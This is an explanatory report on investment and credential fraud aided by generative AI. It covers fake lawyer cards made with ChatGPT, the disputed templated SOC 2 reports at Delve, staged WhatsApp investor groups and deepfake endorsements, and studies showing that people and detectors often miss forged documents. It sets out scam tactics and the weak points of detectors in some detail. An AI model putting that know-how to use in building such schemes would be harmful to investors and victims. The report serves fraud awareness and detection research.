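In Romero's account of the complaint, AI appears only in the sales pitch. The SEC does not appear to claim that a model wrote the biography, and copying one from a website hardly requires AI. However, *Beware of Fraudsters Impersonating Investment Professionals and Firms*, issued jointly by the SEC and the FBI, reports a significant rise in complaints about impersonation schemes and links their growing sophistication partly to AI.

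### Lawyers' credentials made with ChatGPT

The clearest evidence that scammers use generative models to make fake professional credentials comes from outside investment sales, in a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network of accounts, very likely operated from Cambodia, that the company banned and named "False Witness". Its members posed as lawyers who could recover the victims' money.

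They used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms, some of which shared "attorneys". They also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre. They told targets there was nothing to pay until their money was recovered, then demanded deposits, "consultation fees" or a 15% "service fee".

Some of the accounts used OpenAI's models to make fake attorney registration records and bar association membership cards, including one for the New York State Bar Association. Even a genuine card would have been weak proof that its holder could practice law, because the association is a voluntary membership body and the state's courts admit lawyers to practice. But a card with a name and a seal looks official on a phone, and a target from another state or country is unlikely to know the difference between membership and admission.

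A membership card is probably also easier to draw than the identity documents on which image models did badly in Vinogradov's tests, since it has little text and few security features. OpenAI does not say how often the scammers sent the cards or whether any victim relied on one. The network mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. The scammers' messages suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

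OpenAI's investigators found several problems without examining the images. They saw no evidence that the firms held state bar licences, and some street addresses did not appear to exist. The website domains did not match the firms, and would-be clients had to use messaging apps. These checks work against invented lawyers, but less well against someone posing as a real lawyer, whose licence and office address are genuine.

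The network also drafted confidentiality agreements to stop victims from seeking outside help. The agreements may have protected the scam as much as the fake cards did, because a relative or real lawyer would probably have looked up the firm.

### The Delve dispute

Contacting the supposed issuer would have exposed most of the credentials described so far as fake. That check would not reveal the alleged fault in the Delve dispute, because the accounting firms that signed the reports exist.

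Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certifications, and promises to use AI to make the work much faster. In March 2026 an anonymous customer, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company of "fake compliance as a service" in *Delve*. Delve denies it. The dispute is about data security rather than investment returns, but companies show SOC 2 reports to investors as well as customers, and accountants sign both these reports and audits of financial statements.

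#### Who writes a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report has up to five parts, and its value depends on who writes each one. The first is the auditor's opinion. The second is a short statement, signed by the company's managers, that the information they provided is accurate. In the third, the company describes its systems and security measures. The fourth lists the controls, with the auditor's tests of each and the results. The company may add other information in a fifth.

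The company, or a platform it hires, can draft the description and the list of controls. The auditor has to design the tests and write the opinion independently, because a firm that helped set up the controls would be assessing its own work if it also tested them.

#### What DeepDelver alleges

In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a company spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver and other clients then analysed the leaked files. The 575 files consisted of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard.

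DeepDelver found one awkward sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, and an ungrammatical one about security policies in 492. This is good evidence of a common template but doesn't measure how much else the reports shared. The most widely repeated version of the finding, that 493 reports were nearly identical, goes beyond what DeepDelver measured. DeepDelver separately claims that clients supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

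The 259 Type II reports are a more serious concern because they contain test results as well as descriptions. DeepDelver says the tests and conclusions were the same in all of them. Every report stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. Each also stated that no customer had left and that there had been no significant change of key staff during the period.

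If auditors had really asked 259 companies, it would be a remarkable coincidence for none to have had a significant staff change during the period. If each company had a 99% chance of having no such change, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99 to the power of 259, or about 7%. With a 90% chance each, it would be about one in 700 billion. The calculation treats the companies as independent, and the real probability for a growing start-up is unknown, but 90% seems generous.

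DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in the description of its company. If those conclusions were final, the auditor reached them without knowing what system it was assessing.

DeepDelver admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, gave customers false answers based on them and kept quiet about it. The admission makes the story more believable in one respect, because it reflects badly on the writer, but it also shows that the writer has an interest in blaming Delve.

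#### Delve's answer

Delve says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue audit reports. By its account, its platform collects information and produces a draft, then licensed auditors, whom customers can choose, test the controls and issue the final report. Delve also says that overlapping language is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its pre-filled board minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit.

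The leaked files were drafts, so their significance depends on what the auditors did with them. If the auditors replaced the template's results with their own, the identical drafts show only that Delve used poor placeholder text. If they signed the drafts unchanged, as DeepDelver alleges, standard controls would not explain the identical results, because companies with the same controls would still have different staff changes and customer departures. Comparing the drafts with the signed versions would largely settle the question.

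The role of AI is also disputed. DeepDelver describes a product "practically devoid" of AI, made up of forms and ready-made text, which would make this a case of AI-washing rather than AI forgery. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, replies in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the platform runs more than 600 automated tests. He also notes that DeepDelver credits the company's AI with answering 70% of a security questionnaire. DeepDelver's complaint was that many of those answers were false because the AI had relied on the template policies.

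#### What has happened since

Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, offered customers free new audits and halted all automation that touched the audit process. These steps suggest that Delve saw real problems with its auditors, but they are not an admission that it wrote the auditors' conclusions.

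Kaushik also said the evidence pointed to an attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretences, took internal data and used it in a smear campaign. That would explain how the files got out, but not why they contain the same test results.

According to a timeline published by Infinity Compliance, Delve and its backer Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor, parted ways in early April 2026. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three clients that announced they were moving to rival platforms. Both developments show a loss of confidence, but neither establishes what the auditors did. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stresses that the allegations remain unproven.

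The accounting profession has tightened its checks on such reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. The article, which does not mention Delve, warns that some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms, and that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards.

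According to the guidance, reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs may select several, often about five, and compare them. This helps because a customer who receives one report cannot see that hundreds of others contain the same results. The comparison will be less useful if firms start using language models to reword each report, and reviewers would then need to examine the evidence behind the tests.

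A new audit firm may also go some time without any review, because its first is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols in the AICPA's peer review programme, as Pearlman explains in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. Until then it can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled, and a buyer may assume that someone has inspected its work. Pearlman works for Lema, which sells tools for vetting suppliers and so benefits from doubts about audit reports.

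#### Why a real signature is different

A customer who contacts a genuine audit firm can confirm that it issued a report, but that does not show whether anyone did the tests. Madoff's auditor was a licensed accountant, and investors who checked his licence would have found it valid.

*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, by the accountant Oliver, compares the Delve allegations with the case of BF Borgers, a US audit firm that the SEC accused of fabricating audit documentation in work connected with more than 1,500 SEC filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits they examined, and Oliver argues that light penalties had let the firm carry on for years. No one is clearly responsible for checking SOC 2 reports on private companies. The AICPA sets the standards, state boards license the accountants, and the SEC is mainly concerned with public companies.

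A real signature can also mislead the company that displays the report. Fuller allegedly knew that the audit firm in his letter did not exist, but a Delve customer may have believed that an auditor had tested its controls. Scape, a Delve customer, maintained in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve, and that the open question was how well others had checked them. A worthless report leaves the reader with no outside evidence of whether a company's security is good or poor.

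### Seals, ticks and code audits

A website badge can claim an audit, a registration or a verification in one small image. The fake certificates in the SEC's August cases are a documented example of copied official authority. A scammer needs only an ordinary image editor to put a regulator's logo on a page, though generative models may save time on the surrounding design.

Seals from ratings bodies raise a different problem, because the issuer may have a commercial reason to issue them. In 2010 a group of Los Angeles business owners paid $425 to the local Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that rates companies, and obtained an A-minus for a non-existent company they had named Hamas. The bureau's national organisation later expelled the Los Angeles branch. A customer who checked the bureau's website would have found the grade there, just as a search of the SEC's site would have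 led to the false Forms ADV.

Twitter, now X, originally gave its blue tick to prominent people and organisations whose identity it had checked. In November 2022 it began selling the tick for about $8 a month. Within days someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The real company apologised for the confusion. A blue tick beside an investment adviser's name may therefore show little more than that someone paid for a subscription.

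Crypto projects often advertise code audits, which usually examine smart contracts (the programs that hold and move customers' money), not financial accounts. A specialist firm looks for flaws that a thief could exploit and publishes its findings. The findings apply only to the version of the code that the firm examined, and they cannot show that the people running the project are honest.

In April 2023, the crypto exchange Merlin lost about $1.8 million shortly after the security firm CertiK had audited its code. CertiK blamed rogue developers. Its audit report had warned about how much control insiders had over the system, but customers who saw only the claim that CertiK had audited Merlin would have missed the warning.

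## Synthetic testimonials and staged investor groups

An investor who doubts an audit report can phone the audit firm, but usually can't contact the stranger who gave a testimonial. The investor has to judge the testimonial by its story, the face beside it and the number of other people who seem to agree. Generative models can help fake all of these, and some scammers now run chat groups in which the target may be the only real customer.

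### Reviews, photographs and videos

A written review is the easiest testimonial to fake. Sellers have always been able to write one themselves or pay someone else to, so a language model saves them little work on a single review. It saves much more when they need a thousand reviews that each sound like a different person. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose writing software could generate such reviews. Fake reviews were already common. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 UK government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake. Most of these were positive, and the count included reviews that people were paid to write.

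A photograph makes the customer in a testimonial seem more real. Fraudsters often copied one from a stranger's profile or a stock library, and a suspicious reader could sometimes find the original with a reverse image search. That search can't find an original for a newly generated face, because none exists.

Fake video testimonials used to require an actor or an accomplice. A seller can now generate a customer who talks to the camera, or use a famous person's face and voice. The deepfakes in the Morocoin advertisements showed prominent financial professionals, and those in a campaign described below showed a politician. These are endorsements rather than customer stories, but in both, someone other than the seller appears to recommend the investment.

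### A deepfake politician and his reviewers

Group-IB, a security company that sells fraud protection, began one investigation with a sponsored YouTube video of the Dutch politician Geert Wilders. The video imitated a news report and used a clone of his voice. The fake Wilders described a "secret" AI trading platform that could supposedly produce a large passive income, and suggested that he was risking his career by telling ordinary people about it. The claimed risk gave viewers a reason to act quickly and explained why they had not heard of the platform.

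A link led to a fabricated news article with doctored charts and interviews with invented experts. Group-IB traced the campaign to hundreds of web domains and dozens of YouTube channels, some of which the operators had stolen or bought.

The operators also published fake reviews for viewers who would look for a second opinion. These appeared on the operators' own sites, on free blogging services such as Medium and Blogspot, and on a user forum run by the chip maker NXP. The posts often contained invented testimonials, screenshots of profits and instructions for getting started. Some titles sounded sceptical. One Medium post about a platform called TradeSynthIQ promised "The Brutal Truth!!", and the titles of French and Spanish videos asked whether such platforms were scams. Someone who searched for a platform's name and the word "scam" could therefore have found material made by the scammers.

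The reviews all led to the same type of registration page. New customers paid a first deposit of about $100 to $250, and the platform asked for identity documents and images of both sides of their credit card. One registrant had registered 50 of the domains and another 46, although the reviews seemed to come from a variety of sources. Group-IB lists 13 main target countries, including India, the UK, Germany and Japan. The platforms reportedly could not be opened from US or Israeli internet addresses.

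The operators of this campaign used AI to make the Wilders video and the videos explaining the platforms, and they also claimed that AI did the trading. Group-IB does not show that a model wrote the reviews, which a person could have written from a template, or say how many people lost money. It cites a case from Canada's investment industry regulator in which an Ontario man invested thousands of dollars after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk and Justin Trudeau. Fraudsters also altered a CTV News report that had warned about a crypto scam, so that the presenters seemed to recommend the scam.

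### Six accounts and one script

In the scams that OpenAI described in October 2025, the fake supporters spoke to the target directly. One network, probably based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write detailed biographies for fake investment experts and the staff of fictitious trading firms. It then had ChatGPT write social media messages in each character's voice. A written biography helps several operators, perhaps on different shifts, keep a character's story consistent over weeks of conversation.

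A second network, also probably Cambodian, sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a real investment firm. One message reached an OpenAI investigator. A newcomer who joined soon saw about half a dozen accounts discussing investment. One account played the expert, and the others posed as investors with different levels of confidence and experience. Eventually the expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

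The scammers had created the entire conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI could tell because it had both the messages its investigator received and the network's ChatGPT activity. A target would have seen only separate accounts, each sending its own messages. OpenAI does not say whether a model or a person wrote the Chinese original, so translation is the only clear contribution AI made to this conversation. It let people who may have spoken little English play half a dozen English-speaking investors.

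When WhatsApp banned the groups, the network generated messages blaming a competitor for falsely reporting them. Members who believed this could see the ban as a sign that the group was doing well.

#### Why a conversation is more persuasive than a review

A staged investor group looks like several independent witnesses. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 1% chance that an investment group is sound, and that a real member is three times as likely to praise a sound group as a bad one. Praise from one member should raise the newcomer's estimate to about 3%. Praise from five independent members should raise it to about 71%, because the odds triple five times. But if a scammer wrote all five messages, the estimate should stay at 1%, because the scammer would have praised the group either way.

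A staged conversation can also deal with doubts before the target raises them. A supposed beginner asks whether withdrawals are safe, and a supposed veteran answers from experience. The target gets an answer without looking foolish or suspicious, and may identify with the beginner. Reviews on a public site don't offer this kind of exchange.

The operators also decide who is in the group. On a public review site, a cheated customer might post a warning beside the fake praise, but a group's administrator can remove the customer, and newcomers will never know that anyone complained.

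#### A room of about 90

Check Point, which sells security software for phones, describes a much larger group in a campaign that began in October 2025. Text messages impersonating a financial firm brought people into a Hebrew-language WhatsApp group with about 90 members, led by two "experts". Check Point found that members' phone numbers were unreachable and linked to internet phone services, and that caller databases listed the numbers under unrelated names. The members' profile pictures appeared nowhere else online, and nobody in the group disagreed with the experts.

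Some members also messaged targets privately, described their own profits and encouraged them to take part. A private message may feel more honest to the target than a public one because the sender seems to have no audience to impress.

The group posted tables of winning trades every day after the market closed. One table listed a trade in the drug maker Viatris (VTRS) at a price the stock never reached that day. A member could have found this error in the price history without knowing anything about AI.

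After weeks of this, the experts offered access to an "institutional" AI trading platform with claimed returns of 370% to 700% within a few months. Its app was available in Google's and Apple's stores, although Google later removed it. The app contained no trading software and only displayed pages from the scammers' server. The SEC warns in its investor alert *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* that an app's presence in a well-known store does not make it legitimate.

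Check Point states that the experts' profile pictures in this campaign were AI-generated, but it only infers that language models ran the conversations. Unlike OpenAI, it had no record of how the scammers produced the messages. The signs it lists, such as similar wording and timing, would also fit a few people working from templates.

### Small payouts and invented colleagues

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a network, probably based in Cambodia, that combined invented earnings with real money. OpenAI named it "Wrong Number" because one of its text messages reached a company investigator. The network ran "task" scams, which offer high pay for trivial online work and then charge workers to continue. Some of its messages promised high returns on the stock market instead. It wrote to people in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole.

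One supposed employer offered more than $5 for each "like" on TikTok. OpenAI's investigators found sellers charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, so the offer was at least 500 times the market price.

Recruits moved from text messages to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. Some saw a running total of their earnings, and some received a small payment. At least once, a user asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which several characters discussed what they had earned. OpenAI does not say whether anyone who read that conversation had also been paid. Both the payments and the conversation served to raise enthusiasm before the scammers demanded deposits of up to several hundred dollars, crypto transfers to a "merchant", or handling fees.

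A small payout can be more effective than a generated review because the recipient has a true story to tell. The network encouraged recruits to bring in others, sometimes by hosting dinners. Press and consumer reports suggest that some of the companies paid existing workers out of new recruits' joining fees, much as Fuller allegedly paid his earlier investors. OpenAI saw genuine users defending the companies on social media while other "employees" demanded refunds. The defenders were probably sincere, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not have flagged their posts.

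### The WhatsApp investment clubs

The SEC (2025) mentioned AI in its announcement of the $14 million Morocoin case only in the names of two WhatsApp clubs and in its description of the clubs' sales pitch.

The SEC complaint attributes only the deepfake advertisements to a generative model. Besides the trading signals, the sales pitch included an "artificial intelligence program" that, according to AI Wealth's professor, valued SatCommTech, a company that did not exist, at $20 billion. The complaint does not say whether people or models wrote the messages from the professors and assistants, or how the screenshots of winning trades were made.

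The clubs also used members' loyalty to collect more money. Some investors had taken out supposed loans through the platforms, with the club as guarantor, and had to repay them with outside money before they could withdraw anything. AI Wealth's professor called repayment "a battle to protect the reputation and value of the Wealth Club itself". Lane Wealth's assistant said the club would go bankrupt if members did not repay. The clubs thus portrayed victims who hesitated as letting down fellow members, some of whom may have been part of the scheme. Investors who repaid still could not withdraw their money.

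The complaint also shows why so much effort could be worthwhile for so few victims. The SEC traced crypto losses of $7.4 million to 57 investors and losses of $6.6 million in ordinary currency to 26. Some people may appear in both groups, so there were 57 to 83 victims, who lost an average of $169,000 to $246,000 each. No club had more than 31 identified victims. At those sums, a scammer could afford to pay people to play the other members. With models, a scammer can afford to stage the same kind of group for targets with much smaller savings.

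### Whether readers can spot a generated review

When readers have little but the text to go on, it matters whether they can recognise machine writing. In Meng and colleagues' first experiment, 288 UK adults, recruited to reflect the population by age, sex and ethnicity, each judged 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were genuine Amazon reviews, and the other half were written by OpenAI's o1 model, which was instructed to imitate ordinary customers.

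The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They labelled 65.8% of the genuine reviews as real, but also 64.2% of the generated ones. On average they rated their confidence at 67 out of 100. Neither confidence nor familiarity with language models was associated with higher accuracy, though younger people did slightly better. Accuracy rose slightly during the test and then levelled off at about 51.5%.

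The researchers then gave the same reviews to seven language models, three times each. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, and on average they caught only 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 labelled every review real. The o1 model identified the reviews it had written in about one of 75 attempts. These were leading models in early 2025, so current models may perform differently.

Participants were more likely to call a review fake if it had a higher star rating, whether or not it was fake. That suspicion should help against investment testimonials, which tend to be glowing. It may be less useful in a staged group, where some of the fake members sound hesitant.

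Other research mostly agrees that people can't spot machine writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicions of AI authorship in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were 50–52% accurate at identifying AI-written texts where people supposedly described themselves. Of the texts tested, these are probably the closest to a customer's story. In another study the paper cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

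Professional expertise doesn't help much either. According to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, 45 mental health clinicians could not distinguish AI-written advice from an expert's. In another study in the review, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites an important exception, a study in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific clues. Meng and colleagues found no such advantage among people familiar with the models. This may be because familiarity is a looser measure than daily writing, or because the generated reviews in their study were short. The reviews averaged only 66 words, and messages in WhatsApp groups are often even shorter.

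A model's writing style does not show that a testimonial is false, since a real customer may use a model to polish an honest story and a person can invent a customer without one. A guaranteed return or a fee for withdrawals can reveal a scam whether a person or a model wrote the message. Many people ask ChatGPT whether an offer is a scam, and OpenAI estimates that people use it to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That estimate counts uses, not money saved, and OpenAI has an interest in the comparison.

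### Whether fake testimonials change what people invest

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* reports an experiment in which UK consumers shopped on a site resembling Amazon. Five groups saw positive fake reviews of an inferior product, and a control group did not. The fake reviews made people more likely to choose lower-quality products and cost them an estimated 12 cents in welfare for every dollar spent. The effect was smaller among people who distrusted customer reviews and larger among frequent online shoppers. Which?'s *Fake reviews make consumers more than twice as likely to choose poor-quality* reports that in the worst case people were more than twice as likely to pick the poor product.

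Buying a vacuum cleaner is a poor model for joining an investment group. Shoppers can compare features and prices, and they lose a limited sum if they choose badly. People choosing between advisers have less information to compare, so testimonials could influence them more. They also risk much more money, which could make them more careful. The product experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

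In a 2024 experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's market regulator, more than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six opportunities on a simulated social media site. The offers included genuine investments, conventional scams and scams with materials enhanced by widely available AI tools. Participants put 22% more into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones, according to the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*.

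Showing participants general advice about scams before the offers cut investment in the fraudulent ones by 5 percentage points, or 10%. A simulated browser tool that flagged risky offers cut it by 17 points, or 31%. Judging by these figures, participants without a warning put roughly half of their hypothetical money into scams.

The OSC trial shows that AI can make a scam's materials more attractive, but it did not test testimonials separately from the rest of the pitch. Participants also risked no money of their own and did not spend weeks in a chat group. To measure the effect of fake customers, researchers would have to show everyone the same offer and change only the testimonials or the other members of the group. Without such a trial, the claim that fake testimonials lead people to invest is an inference from product reviews, the OSC's mixed materials and the accounts of victims who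 saw many kinds of false proof at once.

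## Detecting forged financial documents

A financial document gives a sceptical reader much more to check than a short review, which offers little except its wording. The reader can look at the page, examine the computer file behind it, add up the figures, and compare them with other documents or with outside records such as share prices.

Examining the page and the file can show that somebody altered a document after its issuer produced it, but not that the issuer was honest. Nathan Fuller's statements from the invented "Digital Currency Capital Group" might have passed any test for alteration, because no earlier version existed to alter. Madoff's own firm printed his false statements. Catching such forgeries requires showing that the contents cannot be true.

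### What three loan reviewers noticed

Loan reviewers regularly read strangers' bank statements, so their work is a fair test of what experienced people notice. Ren and colleagues had AI agents put the names of three fictitious applicants on 47 genuine documents. They then hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors and gave each of them one applicant's package of 42 to 47 forged files. The reviewers did not see the originals or know that anyone had altered the files.

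The team asked reviewers to carry out an ordinary loan review, with a judgement and an explanation for each file. It paid $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows at most about four minutes per file. One reviewer skipped two of the 134 files, leaving 132 judgements. The reviewers cleared 115, called 15 suspicious and said they had too little information on two.

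The team then compared the reviewers' reasons with the genuine originals. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) were based on a real trace of the editing. These were 12 of the "suspicious" judgements and both requests for information. The other three suspicions concerned a large transfer, an account with a zero balance and tax-form amounts that seemed to lack their first digits. All three features were also in the genuine documents, and the tax amounts were less than one dollar.

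Every one of the 14 traces was a mismatched identifier. In nine cases the account number differed between two parts of the same statement. In three, a taxpayer number differed between an applicant's forms. In the last two, a bank's letter no longer matched the brokerage statement beside it. Reviewers were much better at noticing a mismatch within one document than between documents:

| Mismatch in the file | Files judged | Judgements that found it |
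|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only with other documents | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

No reviewer identified a forgery by how it looked. Reviewers complained of cropped transactions or uneven backgrounds, as well as mismatched account numbers, in seven savings statements. The bank's genuine statements have the same shading and layout, so relying on those visual clues would have meant rejecting real ones too. Reviewers also missed the original holder's name in the bookmarks of some pay stubs, although their software may not have displayed it.

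The sample is too small to show how well the profession detects forgeries. Each reviewer saw a different package, so the study cannot separate differences in skill from differences in the packages. It included no genuine files, so it has no false positive rate. Most of the 31 files without a mismatch were credit-card statements, which reviewers might have found harder anyway.

The scoring also depended heavily on two people. One reviewer reported mislabelling results and later changed 18 files from suspicious to clear. The first author, who had supplied the genuine documents, was the only person who decided which concerns reflected a real edit. The paper describes its authors as employees of Scam AI, which sells forgery detection, but also describes them as including independent researchers.

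The study recorded written comments, not loan decisions, so its results do not show that a lender would have accepted nine in ten of these files. A lender might still have phoned the bank. The agents also did not try forging a statement with inflated profits, which would have given reviewers sums to check.

### What the file records

A PDF can contain information that is not visible on the page. It may record which software produced it and when. It also stores text, fonts and images as separate objects. A forger who changes the visible page may leave the old contents in the file.

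Millet and colleagues built a program that looks for such remnants. It examines a PDF's metadata, structure, fonts and images, and checks whether one object covers another. It also uses text recognition to read the visible page and compares the result with the text stored in the file. In one falsified medical certificate, the two versions named different doctors. The program scored the file 54 out of 100, a "high" risk.

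An unaltered letter scored 33, a "moderate" risk, mainly because it lacked a block of metadata that many ordinary programs never write. The researchers describe only three example files and give no error rates. They also worked with medical certificates, so the program's accuracy on bank statements is unknown.

A checker who has genuine files from the same issuer can set a stricter standard. The prototype in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) gives each file a suspicion score and flags anything above 49. At that threshold, it caught all the simpler test forgeries and flagged no genuine documents when it had data on the issuer's files. Without that data, it flagged every genuine document as well.

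Changing the threshold did not fix the version without issuer knowledge, which no longer flagged any files at 59. The version with issuer knowledge made no errors on these files at 39 either, and at 59 it still caught 60% of the forgeries without a false alarm. That margin is useful because another bank's files may score differently from the test files. Even so, the version with issuer knowledge accepted a more skilful forgery in the test as authentic.

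File checks also require the original file. A screenshot or a photograph of a printout preserves none of the PDF's structure, and sellers in chat groups usually send screenshots. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on identity documents, high-resolution scans retain fine printing. Phone photographs contain traces of the camera's sensor, but blur and compression can hide signs of editing.

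Genuine characters on a scanned page have slight colour distortions that characters inserted later lack, according to *Scanned documents forensics* (Gardella, 2025). A checker can therefore sometimes find an insertion without the original PDF. This does not help with a statement that a forger composed in full, printed and then scanned, because all its characters were scanned together.

### Detectors that examine images

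When only an image is available, a detection program can look for traces of editing or generation in its pixels. Researchers often evaluate these programs by AUC, the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on receipts and forms edited with AI image tools. They changed one numeric field in each of 4,061 genuine images, typically less than 1% of the picture. The test used 812 of the forgeries and their 812 originals.

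TruFor, a leading general detector, had an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.96 in its developers' own test on photographs. DocTamper, trained on forged documents, scored 0.563, down from 0.98 on its own test set. OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked only whether any number had been altered, scored 0.509, no better than chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

TruFor's score may have dropped because the images were documents instead of photographs, or because the edits were made by AI instead of ordinary software. The experiment cannot separate these two causes. The benchmark is also less financial than its title suggests, since many of the changed fields were telephone numbers or addresses and the set contains no bank or brokerage statements.

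#### Why documents are harder than photographs

Part of the problem is that the typical edit is small. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight collections of forged documents, receipts, identity cards and other images of text, without retraining them, because a business that buys a detector may have no labelled forgeries to train it on. Forged areas covered 0.27% to 4.17% of the average image, depending on the collection, compared with 10–30% in standard collections of edited photographs.

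These detectors give each pixel a score between 0 and 1 and usually mark those above 0.5 as forged. On documents, they often scored forged pixels higher than genuine ones but still below 0.5, so they left nearly all the forged pixels unmarked.

The team measured this with F1, which combines how much of the forged area a detector finds with how much of the area it marks is forged. A perfect score is 1. The two best detectors averaged 0.34, and no detector met the team's modest standard for reliability, which was to reach 0.3 on at least six of the eight collections.

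Lowering the threshold helped some detectors. On a collection of altered text, one improved from 0.10 to 0.26 when the team chose a new threshold using ten sample images, and to 0.32 when they used 200. But the team picked mostly promising cases for this experiment, and one detector got worse because its scores were nearly the same for every pixel.

Training on documents did not solve the problem either. The DocTamper model scored 0.91 on documents like those it was trained on, but only 0.05 on a collection of receipts. TruFor, which was trained only on photographs, scored 0.66 on the same receipts. A detector can evidently learn to recognize the work of one set of forgers, or the output of one forging program, without learning much about forgery in general.

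DOCFORGE-BENCH mainly measures whether detectors can find the altered part of a document already known to be forged. Its scores exclude genuine images, so they do not show how often a detector would wrongly flag a genuine document. According to the paper, its datasets predate AI editing, although one of them, a set of fictional identity cards, includes text replaced by AI.

In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fake documents are harder to detect than other fake photographs. They put 545 photographs of real documents and 545 other photographs through the same image generators, then ran six detectors on both sets. All six had a lower AUC on documents, by an average of about 7 percentage points. When each detector was set to accept 95% of the real images, the strongest caught 73% of the fakes among ordinary photographs but only 59% among documents.

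The researchers attributed much of the gap to blank areas of the page. Signs of generation were clearest around the edges of letters and weak in empty areas, but many detectors examine only a square from the middle of an image. The same detector caught 45% of fakes in areas without text and 63% in areas dense with text. Scores for dense text also ran lower overall, which made detectors look worse there at the standard threshold. Both teams therefore found that a fixed threshold hid useful evidence in the detectors' scores.

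#### Newer detectors and newer image models

Fu and colleagues then built AIGDoc, a larger collection with equal numbers of real and AI-made document images. Nine existing detectors averaged between 51% and 70% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). The team's own detector improved from 69.5% to 79.1% when it analyzed the area with the most text, and to 85.3% when the team also trained it on documents.

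Detectors did worst on images of documents created on a computer, the study's closest match to an electronic bank statement. The document-trained detector scored 65.6% on edits by one AI model and exactly 50% on edits by another. One existing detector was right only 8.3% of the time on the first model's edits, because it had learned a difference between real and fake photographs that is reversed in electronic documents. Fu and colleagues leave screenshots and app interfaces, which matter most in investment groups, to future research.

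Wu and colleagues also tested forgeries made with GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, the study used more than 3,000 forged receipts and forms. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, and TruFor and DocTamper scored only 0.599 and 0.585. GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own forgeries as genuine, and more detailed instructions made its results worse. ChannelNews does not report how often the model accepted genuine documents, so the 85% could reflect a tendency to classify every document as genuine.

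*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports better results, including 95.77% accuracy on a set of GPT-Image-2 images. Its detector also averaged 78.7 out of 100 on several collections of altered documents, compared with 67.4 for the best of three specialist programs. The developers ran the test themselves, and the GPT-Image-2 set does not appear to be limited to documents. Still, the figures suggest that detectors can improve on the poor results of older ones.

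Simiao Ren of Scam AI is an author of much of the discouraging research, namely the loan-reviewer study, AIForge-Doc, DOCFORGE-BENCH and the GPT-Image-2 test. But Fu and colleagues, who work at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, reached similar conclusions with different images, as did Das and colleagues with identity cards. When Das's team tested publicly available models on unfamiliar synthetic cards at strict security settings, even the strongest accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

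### Checking the contents

Some forgeries that are hard to detect from their pixels look suspicious when read. In one example from AIForge-Doc, the forgers changed a price on an Indonesian receipt from 27,500.00 to 15,710.64. Indonesian shops no longer use sen, the hundredths of a rupiah, so the 64 at the end should look strange. In another, a form's "2019/2020" became "2319/2920". A changed receipt total would also usually not match the prices above it, but Wu and colleagues did not test a program that added up the items.

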